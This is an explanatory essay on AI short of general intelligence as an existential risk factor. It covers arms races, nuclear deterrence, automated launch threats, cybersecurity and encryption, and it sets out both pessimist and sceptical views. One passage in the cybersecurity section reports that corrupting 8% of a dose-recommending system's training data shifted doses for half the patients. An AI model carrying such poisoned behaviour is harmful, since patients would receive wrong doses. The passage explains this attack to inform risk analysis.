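# AI short of general intelligence as an existential risk factor: arms races, great-power tension, cybersecurity and encryption

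## What an existential risk factor is, and which AI systems are meant

An existential risk factor is anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens humanity's ability to respond to one, even if it would not be one itself. Artificial intelligence (AI) could be a risk factor without matching human abilities in every area or acting against people. It might intensify rivalry between nuclear-armed states, make their weapons easier to find, give their leaders less time to think, or weaken the computer security and encryption that modern societies depend on. Researchers disagree about how large these effects are, and some think AI makes the world safer on balance.

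### Existential catastrophe

Academic work on the subject largely begins with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how severely. The worst class, existential risks, are both global and "terminal", meaning that the outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, nor does a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom also excluded a smaller nuclear exchange, for instance between India and Pakistan, but thought the consequences of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been persistent enough to qualify.

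In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) kept the idea but simplified the wording, defining existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is therefore human extinction or another permanent loss of most of that potential, such as an unrecoverable global collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. A new dark age that eventually ends would not qualify.

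It is hard to prove that AI is an existential risk factor through its effects on war and hacking, because an existential catastrophe has to do permanent damage. Showing that AI makes terrible events more likely is not enough. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people might still leave survivors able to rebuild, in which case it would not count as an existential catastrophe under these definitions. Bostrom added that a risk is not acceptable just because humanity can endure it.

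### Risks and risk factors

A war between great powers (states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them against one another) might not end humanity by itself, as a large enough asteroid could, but it would create several other ways for that to happen. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the usual reasons. War could push states to use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

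In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord described measuring such a factor by how far total existential risk would fall if the factor were removed and nothing else changed. His rough guess was that removing great-power war from the coming century would reduce the total by a tenth. This measure uses the same unit as the risk from asteroids, so the two can be compared, and someone who works on easing tension between China and America may do more to reduce existential risk than someone who tracks asteroids.

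The arithmetic behind the test is short. Call the catastrophe X and fix a period, say a century. Then:

P(X) = P(war) × P(X given war) + P(no war) × P(X given no war)

Suppose that without AI the chance of a great-power war is 10%, and that X has a 5% chance of happening if there is a war and a 1% chance if there isn't. These numbers, like all those in the table, are invented. The chance of X is then 1.4%, made up of 0.5% with war and 0.9% without. If AI raises the chance of war to 12% and changes nothing else, the chance of X rises to 1.48%, an increase of 0.08 percentage points.

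| Invented case | Chance of war | X given war | X given no war | Chance of X | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10% | 5% | 1% | 1.40% | – |
| AI makes war likelier | 12% | 5% | 1% | 1.48% | 0.08 points |
| AI makes war harder to survive | 10% | 5.8% | 1% | 1.48% | 0.08 points |
| AI weakens humanity in peacetime | 10% | 5% | 1.09% | 1.48% | 0.08 points |
| AI makes war both likelier and harder to survive | 12% | 5.8% | 1% | 1.58% | 0.18 points |

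If AI changes only the chance of war, the added risk equals that change multiplied by the gap between the chance of X with war and the chance without it, which here is 2 percentage points times 4 percentage points. Raising the chance of war by a fifth therefore raises the chance of X by only about 6%, because most of the danger in the example has nothing to do with war. If the gap were zero, AI would not be an existential risk factor by this route, however many wars it caused. War must also be the cause of the gap. International tension can produce both wars and reckless weapons programmes, and in that case preventing the war alone would leave part of the danger in place.

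A risk factor can change how often crises occur or how well people survive them, and the table shows that a modest change in either can do the same damage. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide humanity's protection into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people live through it and rebuild. They discuss only extinction, but the layers fit the formula well, since the chance of war depends on prevention and what a war leads to depends on response and resilience. An AI system that hurries generals into a decision weakens prevention, while one that helps someone cripple power grids and communications during a war weakens response and resilience.

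The chance of war likewise depends on how many crises arise and how many of them go wrong. Ord describes the Soviet submarine B-59, which a US warship tried to force to the surface with warning charges on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The submarine had been out of radio contact for days, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. The ventilation had failed, and men were fainting from heat and carbon dioxide. The captain ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. The failed ventilation and lost radio contact were large risk factors that day, though neither was itself an existential risk.

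The contributions of different risk factors overlap, so they cannot be added up. In the second row of the table, abolishing war would lower the chance of X by 0.48 points and abolishing AI would lower it by 0.08, but abolishing both would still lower it by only 0.48, because all the harm AI does in that row comes through war. Stories in which two disasters combine also tend to sound more likely than they are. As Ord reminded Wiblin and colleagues, if two independent events each have a one in a hundred chance, the chance of both happening is only one in ten thousand, so such a story needs a link that makes one disaster more likely when the other happens. Ord also worried that people would use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on, because almost anything affects humanity's survival a little. Calling AI a risk factor therefore means very little without an estimate of how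 large a factor it is.

AI could also lower existential risk, which would make it what Ord calls a security factor. If AI cut the chance of war in the example from 10% to 8%, existential risk would fall by 0.08 percentage points instead of rising by that amount. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI may help humanity deal with the dangers it faces, but they set out to identify the ways AI could do harm and do not settle whether it raises or lowers the risk overall.

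### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

Writers on AI policy have often divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses the technology to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out structural risk. A technology can change people's circumstances so that competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices, even though nobody misuses it and it works as designed.

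Their example is the European railway system of 1914. On one prominent reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped turn a series of largely defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. If the timetables did have this effect, it didn't require anyone to misuse the railways or any train to break down.

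How to respond to a danger depends on its type. A government can address misuse by keeping the technology away from malicious people, and accidents by demanding better engineering. When the risk is structural, replacing any one person does little to reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it is often more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

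Few real events belong to only one kind. When a self-driving Uber car killed someone in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' cars. They also needed to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. These pressures were a structural cause of the accident. Armed forces face similar pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

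The nuclear dangers that people attribute to AI are mostly structural, but accidents and misuse can still trigger a crisis. For example, a warning system could give a false alarm, or a criminal gang could attack a power grid when tensions are already high.

### Near-term, narrow and pre-AGI AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen took their vocabulary from Baum (2020), *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*. Baum calls AI near-term if it already exists or if developers are building it with a clear path to deployment, and long-term if it has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI falls between the two. Because the near-term category is defined by feasibility and the long-term category by capability, Baum notes that long-term AI might arrive quite soon and near-term AI might stay in use for decades, especially in armed forces, which keep equipment for a very long time. Baum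 cites a 2016 report that some US nuclear weapon systems still used eight-inch floppy disks of 1970s design, and imagines a 1960s B-52H bomber still running 2020 algorithms in the 2050s. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, likewise found that the near-term and long-term labels combine four separate dimensions, and urged researchers to make clear which they mean.

Baum also warned that the terms made sense only from the perspective of 2019 and 2020, and they have since become dated. So has "narrow AI", which Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen used in 2022 for the systems from which they traced indirect paths to existential risk. Narrow AI means a system built for one sort of task, such as recognising faces or recommending videos. The phrase does not fit the agents of 2026, which are general-purpose systems that use software tools to work through long jobs by themselves.

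METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take an expert about 12 hours. The estimate is uncertain, with a range from about 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. It dates from March. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that capabilities have continued to rise and are getting harder to measure.

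An agent that can do a day's skilled work is still not artificial general intelligence (AGI), if AGI means AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people. METR's update included tasks that require judgement and have no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

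"Pre-AGI AI" is a better name for AI short of AGI, because it implies neither that the system is new nor that it is narrow. It covers everything from a program that only sorts satellite images to an agent that writes and tests software for a day. Because the term is so broad, it matters which kind of system each argument depends on. An argument about software that hunts for submarines may not apply to a general-purpose agent. The date of the evidence also matters, since what AI could not do in 2022 is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

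### Rivals, deterrents, software and codes

The arguments about pre-AGI AI draw on a few ideas from international relations and computer security.

A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A state that builds missile defences may want only protection, but its rival fears that its own missiles will no longer deter and builds more of them. The first state takes this as proof of hostile intent, and both end up more heavily armed and no safer. The dilemma is worst when preparations for defence and attack look alike, as they often do in computer networks. A state may break into a rival's systems only to watch for coming attacks, but the rival cannot tell this from preparation for an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention this "cybersecurity dilemma" among the pressures that AI could make worse.

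Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation, which works only if enough weapons would survive an attack, along with the people and communications needed to order their use. States preserve this second-strike capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. While each side has it, neither gains by striking first. A state that fears being disarmed by a counterforce attack, one aimed at its nuclear weapons rather than its cities, has a reason to use those weapons in a crisis before it loses them, even if such an attack would fail.

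A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something its makers never intended, such as hand over data or control of the machine. Large programs contain many such flaws. Attackers look for them to break in and defenders look for them to make repairs, so a tool that finds vulnerabilities helps both. Which side benefits more depends largely on who finds a flaw first and how long the owners of affected machines take to install the repair. Computers in hospitals, power stations and factories can go years without these repairs.

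Public-key cryptography lets strangers communicate securely. Older methods of encryption require both parties to share a secret key beforehand. With public-key cryptography, each party has a pair of keys, one published and one private. Anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the holder of the private key can read. The holder can also use the private key to sign a document, and anyone can check the signature with the published key. Web browsing, online banking and software updates all rely on this. It is secure only if certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number, are too hard to solve. People believe they are, mostly because everyone who has tried to solve them has failed. Someone who found a fast solution could read private traffic, including messages recorded years earlier, and could forge signatures, for instance to disguise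 a malicious program as a genuine update.

### Three views

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, among others, think that AI short of general intelligence may already be raising existential risk, and they map causal paths from existing systems to dangers such as nuclear war. Sceptics reply that the added risk is small, or that AI makes the world more stable by giving leaders better information and defenders better tools. Others think the main danger is the race to build AGI, and that pre-AGI systems matter mainly because of how they affect that race.

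People who hold these views disagree on matters of fact, such as whether competition over AI makes great powers more likely to fight, whether AI can find and destroy hidden nuclear forces, and whether using AI in weapons, warning systems and command makes a crisis more likely to escalate. They also disagree about whether AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders, and whether it can break today's encryption before engineers replace it. Finally, they disagree about whether a war or a breakdown in computer security could become an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks humanity would almost certainly recover will put the added existential risk near zero, even if their answers to the other questions are alarming.

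## The view that AI short of general intelligence already raises existential risk

People who hold this view think that AI systems already in use are straining relations between states, computer security and public debate, and that humanity relies on all three to avoid nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other known dangers. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make the fullest case, and their argument requires no capabilities beyond those AI had in 2022.

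### Ordinary weaknesses acting together

The argument rests on an idea about how catastrophes happen. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, an essay first published in 2018, objected that researchers had concentrated on single events that could finish humanity off, such as a supervolcano or a nuclear war. Past civilisations often declined slowly, as several problems made one another worse, and even a small shock could bring down a society that was already weak. The essay borrows a formula from disaster research:

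Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people succumb to it, and the exposure is where the two meet. A major earthquake, for example, is a risk only where buildings or institutions that could fail stand in an earthquake zone.

Nobody has measured these three quantities for AI, but the risk is their product, so many small effects might matter in combination. If AI raised each quantity by 10%, the risk would rise by 33%, though no single change would look alarming.

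People create some vulnerabilities on purpose. A state that keeps its missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack accepts a higher chance of launching them by accident. An intelligence service that finds a flaw in widely used software may keep it secret to use against a rival. AI could worsen both weaknesses, by leaving less time to check a warning or by helping someone else find the same flaw. Liu and colleagues also worry about unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda. None of these is a catastrophe by itself, but together they could damage international relations so badly that states fail to cooperate to limit climate change or dangerous biological research.

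### The causal map

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a diagram, with AI on the left and recognised sources of existential risk on the right. These sources include nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change, lasting dictatorship and unaligned AGI (AGI whose goals conflict with humanity's). The middle shows what AI affects: cybersecurity, social media, and states' relations with one another, with corporations and with their own citizens. Some lines lead to general weaknesses, such as poor political decisions, that would hamper the response to any danger.

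Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that fear of a shift of power towards Asia could be enough to start an AI arms race, even if the shift itself were not dangerous. China published a plan in 2017 to become a leader in AI, and in 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, warned that America's technological predominance was "under threat". States in a race have less reason to cooperate and more reason to skimp on safety or build autonomous weapons. They also have less attention for other dangers, much as COVID-19 is said to have distracted governments from climate change and nuclear proliferation. If developers were still skimping on safety when they built AGI, the result could be catastrophic.

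If great-power competition turned military, a nuclear first strike would become more likely. Smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, with widespread famine and possibly extinction. Rivalry could also tempt states to develop biological weapons, and little prevents them from doing so. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

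In cybersecurity, AI helps attackers design intrusions tailored to a particular target. Defenders can use AI to watch their networks, but attackers may be able to corrupt the data it learns from. In one example, adding 8% faulty data to the training set of a system that recommends drug doses changed the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that experts disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, but they find the case for attackers persuasive.

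They connect cybersecurity to existential risk only through its effect on relations between states. For instance, repeated intrusions raise tension, and a state that can read its rival's secrets, or better hide its own, may be more willing to strike first.

The remaining paths to existential risk are simpler. Recommendation algorithms and faked videos could divide and mislead the public, which would make pandemics and climate change harder to manage. Malicious users could use AI to design pathogens, governments could use AI surveillance to make a dictatorship permanent, and technology companies could avoid regulation by lobbying. Training large models also emits carbon.

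In the diagram, tension between states affects five of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's six sources of risk, while AI surveillance affects only one. They therefore suggest that researchers give priority to relations between states, though they call such deductions "speculative at best".

A later model, from *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), has a shorter geopolitical path in which countries race to develop AI, tension rises, and an incident starts a war. Chin calls the risk second-order because the harm comes from how states react to AI, not from anything an AI system does. The risk is also non-linear, meaning that a small incident can have very large effects.

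Chin cites the Cold War as a precedent, because the superpowers never fought each other directly but made wars in countries such as Vietnam and Afghanistan larger and more intense. This only partly supports the argument, since decades of bitter rivalry passed without the great-power war that the path is supposed to lead to. Chin also counts several million deaths as a catastrophe, so the path can end well short of a permanent loss. And because almost any incident could start the war, we can't tell from the model how much of the danger comes from AI.

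Chin disagrees with Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about cyberattacks. Chin treats them as a separate route to catastrophe, because they could damage critical infrastructure and supply chains without a war between states. If that is right, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's 2022 map leaves out an important line.

### Deterrence scholars and arms-control groups

James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, reaches a similar conclusion from deterrence theory. He starts from the stability–instability paradox, in which nuclear weapons discourage large wars but leave room for small ones because each side expects the other to stop short of a nuclear exchange. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, Johnson (2025) argues that AI makes these small conflicts more likely to grow. AI speeds up military operations, so leaders have less time to think. Operators cannot see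 the reasoning behind its recommendations, so they find them hard to question, and it can mistake a routine manoeuvre for a hostile one.

Johnson imagines a crisis in 2030 that begins when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Each side's AI systems treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. The story shows how one step could lead to the next, but it is not evidence of how likely the steps are, because Johnson chose each one. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, Johnson's earlier book, *AI and the Bomb*, describes an "AI-security dilemma" that is more volatile than older ones. The book also considers whether a third party could use AI to provoke a nuclear war between others.

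*Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls nuclear instability an underrepresented catastrophic risk from AI. One of its scenarios involves attacks with small AI-guided drones, which could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. The victim might eventually threaten military force to stop the attacks, which would raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

Several arms-control groups made much the same case in 2026. In July, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). Its list of dangers resembles the 2022 map: sharper competition between nuclear-armed states, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and information warfare that destroys the trust negotiation depends on. It adds that AI in nuclear systems leaves little time for human judgement. In the Arms Control Association's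 *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, wrote that AI and nuclear war can no longer be "understood or governed in isolation". He fears that commanders under pressure will choose from algorithm-generated lists of options that leave out the more creative ways to end a crisis.

These statements show that many people who know nuclear weapons well share the worry, but they don't provide new measurements of the risk or separate AI's effect from that of other problems. *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), an account of the Vatican meeting by Pugwash, a long-standing organisation of scientists opposed to nuclear weapons, says that AI poses acute questions for deterrence but that the nuclear order is "fundamentally flawed" anyway. Supporters of the view can reply that those flaws are what could allow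 a new technology to destabilise the system.

### Events since 2022

Some of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's conjectures look stronger than they did in 2022. They expected governments to see AI as a race, and Chin quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, saying that the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. They expected the race to weaken safety precautions, and the Trump administration has revoked an earlier executive order on AI safety. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) says that decision dangerously puts innovation ahead of safety, and reports that America, Russia and China are all bringing AI into their armed forces. On public debate, the Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) notes that Donald Trump has shared AI-generated videos promoting a medical conspiracy theory. The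 evidence on pathogens is mixed. Chin cites one review that found little support for the claim that public language models significantly increase biological risk, and another study that found recent models could significantly help someone trying to make a weapon.

Most of this evidence concerns the first steps of the paths. It shows that states are competing over AI and that faked videos circulate, but not that either has brought a great-power war closer. The *Bulletin* also describes a "full-blown arms race" among the major powers, but its evidence is China's growing number of warheads and the modernisation of American, Russian and Chinese delivery systems, all of which can be explained without AI. In January it set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, nearer to midnight than ever before. The setting combines nuclear, climate, biological and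 AI dangers, so it cannot show how much AI contributed.

### From a causal path to a net effect

The main objection is that a path to catastrophe can exist and still add almost no risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give no probabilities, and the size of the risk depends heavily on them. Suppose that competition over AI raises the chance of severe tension between great powers this century from 50% to 60%, that severe tension raises the chance of war from 5% to 15%, and that war raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from 1% to 5%. If AI acts only through this chain, it adds 10% × 10% × 4%, or 0.04 percentage points, to existential risk. If each link is only a third as strong, it adds about 0.0015 points. These numbers are invented, and the map is consistent with both results.

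Counting the lines on the map does not solve this problem, because one strong line can matter more than five weak ones, and the lines overlap. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which models several routes from smaller conflicts to catastrophe, warns that treating routes separately understates the total risk if they reinforce one another, and may count the same danger more than once if they share a cause. Most of the lines that run through relations between states share a cause, which is tension between the great powers. Overlap can also help, according to the same paper, because improving one factor that appears on several routes, such as the time leaders have to decide, could make all of them safer at once.

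The map also leaves out AI's benefits, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge, so it cannot establish that AI raises existential risk overall, however many harmful paths it includes. That would require estimating the benefits as well and subtracting them. The same system can have both good and bad effects. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance, which could help governments catch someone engineering a pandemic, but could also help a dictator find opponents and reveal the positions of nuclear weapons that were previously safe from attack. In a talk summarised by NSI, a research firm, Johnson described how AI might make nuclear weapons safer, improve command procedures, limit the consequences of errors and support arms control.

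Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen reply, following Bostrom, that even an improbable danger can deserve attention when so much is at stake. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point would save 800,000 lives on average, not counting future generations. This is a good reason to study the paths before anyone knows how large the risk is, but not to believe that the risk is large or that AI raises it on balance, since the same stakes also make AI's possible benefits more valuable.

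Another reply is that people can often address one way AI could cause harm without knowing AI's net effect. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly wants a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, but it also wants more AI in science and medicine. A government that thought AI made the world safer overall could still agree to both, because it can keep AI out of launch decisions and use it in hospitals. In its declaration, the Assembly also asks governments to make it possible to coordinate a slowdown of the most advanced AI. A general slowdown would delay the benefits along with the harms, so the case for it depends much more on AI's net effect.

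## The view that the added risk is small or that AI makes the world steadier

Some sceptics trust nuclear deterrence to survive any advance in computing, and some expect AI to help rivals understand one another. Others think that talk of existential risk draws attention to the wrong things. Several sceptics worry a good deal about AI, but for other reasons.

### Why nuclear deterrence may survive

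The political scientist James Fearon makes the case for deterrence in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Fearon uses "AGI" for everything from current language models to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so his argument also covers AI short of general intelligence. A weaker system could not disarm a nuclear power if a superintelligent one couldn't.

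Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on its allies and on the size of its army and economy. A nuclear-armed state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population, 2% of China's and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either country. America's thousands of extra warheads do not change this, and Fearon argues that an economic boom driven by AI would not change it either. He compares older wars to wrestling matches, which favour the stronger side. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of escalation, so a weak state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

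To undo this, AI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. That means thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse against a real enemy. A hypothetical plan with 1,000 independent steps, all of which had to work, would succeed about 37% of the time if each step were 99.9% reliable, and about once in 23,000 attempts if each were 99% reliable. A real plan could survive some failures, but without a test the attacker could not know which figure was closer to the truth.

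The threatened state would also respond, and many of the responses require no advanced AI. It could build decoys, disconnect its command computers from outside networks, or use printed codes. If a general chose a route by tossing a coin in private, even a superintelligent system could not predict the route before the order went out. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, America could move missile submarines to Lake Superior and Russia could move some to Lake Baikal. States can also get round missile defences. Russian worries about American defences seem to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

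Fearon expects AI to matter more in conventional war, where it might help a state seize or hold territory that neither side considers vital. He guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. Hacking might slightly discourage war, since a general who suspects the enemy has broken into his computers cannot be sure a complicated operation will work. The exception would be a state that could clear its own systems of intruders while crippling its rival's communications.

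Fearon thinks AI's worst effects on security will come from individuals and small groups who use it to make biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include both dangers in their analysis, so he disagrees with them mainly about the risk from great-power war.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) answers that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states "quick on the trigger in a crisis". Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, likewise argues that what leaders believe about advanced AI matters more for stability than what it can do. Fearon partly agrees: he thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely, but that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more serious risk. He also admits that some countermeasures, such as missiles that need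 no contact with their commanders after launch, are themselves dangerous.

Much of the risk then depends on whether frightened people start wars they would rather avoid. Mueller considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident, which suggests that leaders who expect retaliation will usually hold back. The B-59 incident is a reason for doubt, because it nearly led to a nuclear launch that no leader had ordered. How states react to new tracking technology should provide better evidence. If they build more decoys and submarines, deterrence is adjusting as Fearon expects. If they put missiles on higher alert or allow less time to check warnings, AI is adding to the danger even if a first strike would never have worked.

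### Clearer information between rivals

Another hope is that AI will prevent some crises. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, argues that most crises escalate because adversaries misread each other, not because they want war. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's strength and intentions, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AGI might reduce such uncertainty by simulating the effects of a blockade or a round of sanctions, including how the other side would interpret it. Governments could each build their own system and agree on common formats for the inputs and results, so that they could compare forecasts.

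Kreps wrote this about AGI, which she expected in 15 to 30 years. She considers the period before AGI the most dangerous because states cannot easily observe how capable their rivals' AI is. She wants to shorten that period through faster and more open development. Her view of AI short of AGI is therefore closer to the pessimists' view, unless existing systems can already do some of the forecasting she has in mind.

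Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt that AI can forecast a nuclear crisis reliably, or that anyone would know if it did. There are no real test data for a war between nuclear superpowers, so a government would struggle to tell a good forecast from a misleading one. Kreps acknowledges that leaders might treat a flawed forecast as neutral truth, and that a state hoping for an advantage might keep its systems secret. Researchers could test this partly by recording AI forecasts of smaller disputes in advance and comparing them with those of experienced diplomats. A good record would be encouraging, but it would not show that the same system could predict a nuclear crisis.

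AI could also help states check that others are keeping their promises. In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, which reviews research up to January 2023, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) compared several geopolitical uses of AI. They thought only information gathering, which includes checking rivals' claims about their capabilities, was likely to reduce tension. They expected the other uses to make the world less stable.

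A program that counts missile launchers in satellite images could help inspectors enforce a treaty, but if it could also track the launchers hour by hour, it would help an attacker destroy them. So the effect of monitoring depends on how much it reveals and how quickly. Agreements about AI itself would be harder to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the RAND collection, argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to search a state's economic and military secrets to tell them apart.

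### Threats that are hard to take back

Automation might prevent some attacks by making nuclear threats more believable. A state that threatens to use nuclear weapons against a rival able to retaliate risks its own destruction, so the rival may think the threat is a bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the program will carry out its instructions however disastrous the result.

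A simple model shows when such a threat should work. Let *q* be the chance of a nuclear attack if the target defies the threat, and *a* the chance of an accidental attack if it complies. If defiance is worth B to the target and an attack would cost it L, the target does better to comply when:

(q − a) × L > B

Automation strengthens the threat by raising *q*, the chance that a country will be attacked if it refuses to give in. But an unreliable system also raises *a*, the chance that the country will be attacked even if it gives in, so it has less to gain from doing so.

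Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys about an imaginary crisis in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other a computer launches automatically when Russia's warning systems detect NATO's attack. Members of the public each read one version, while Members of Parliament (MPs) read both. The table gives the effect of making the threat automatic.

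| Respondents | Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for defying the threat | Expected chance of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher | Lower, but not statistically significant | Higher |
| 117 British MPs, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

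In the first survey, the share of respondents who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20%. The second survey used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision, and the effect on willingness to back down was less clear. The MPs were less willing to defy the automatic threat even though they did not think it more likely that Russia would carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to voters.

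The first survey does not fit the simple model well. Respondents thought automation raised the chance of an attack after defiance by about 12 points and the chance of an accident without defiance by about 13, so it gave them no added safety reason to comply. Yet more of them wanted to comply. They may have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO backed down, or they may have been frightened by the idea of a computer in charge. The surveys also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat was real, but in an actual crisis a government might doubt that the system was on.

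An automatic nuclear threat could serve defence or aggression. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz describe the Soviet Dead Hand system as fundamentally defensive. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. An enemy would then have less to gain from killing the leaders first. Some American strategists want their country to have a similar system. But Russia could also invade a neighbour and use an automatic threat to keep NATO from helping it.

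An automated threat is convincing because it is hard to stop, but this also makes it dangerous after a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of American missiles was a computer error and did not report it. In a fully automatic system, no one could make that decision. Its designers could let someone override it, but an enemy who knew this would have more reason to suspect a bluff. If both sides automated their threats, neither could back down.

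Schwartz and Horowitz therefore advise states not to build these systems, even though they think some leaders will be tempted. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes a "broad but loose consensus" among nuclear-armed states for keeping a person involved in launch decisions, but Schwartz and Horowitz say Russia has made no such pledge. Automation could make the world safer only if it deterred more attacks than it caused by mistake. The surveys measure part of the deterrent effect, but no survey can measure the number of mistaken attacks, which depends on how often warning systems fail and how many of those failures would lead to a launch.

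### Present harms and slow institutions

Some critics object mainly to the emphasis on existential risk, rather than to particular claims about war. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, released a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that governments can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, so a focus on extinction takes attention away from surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers.

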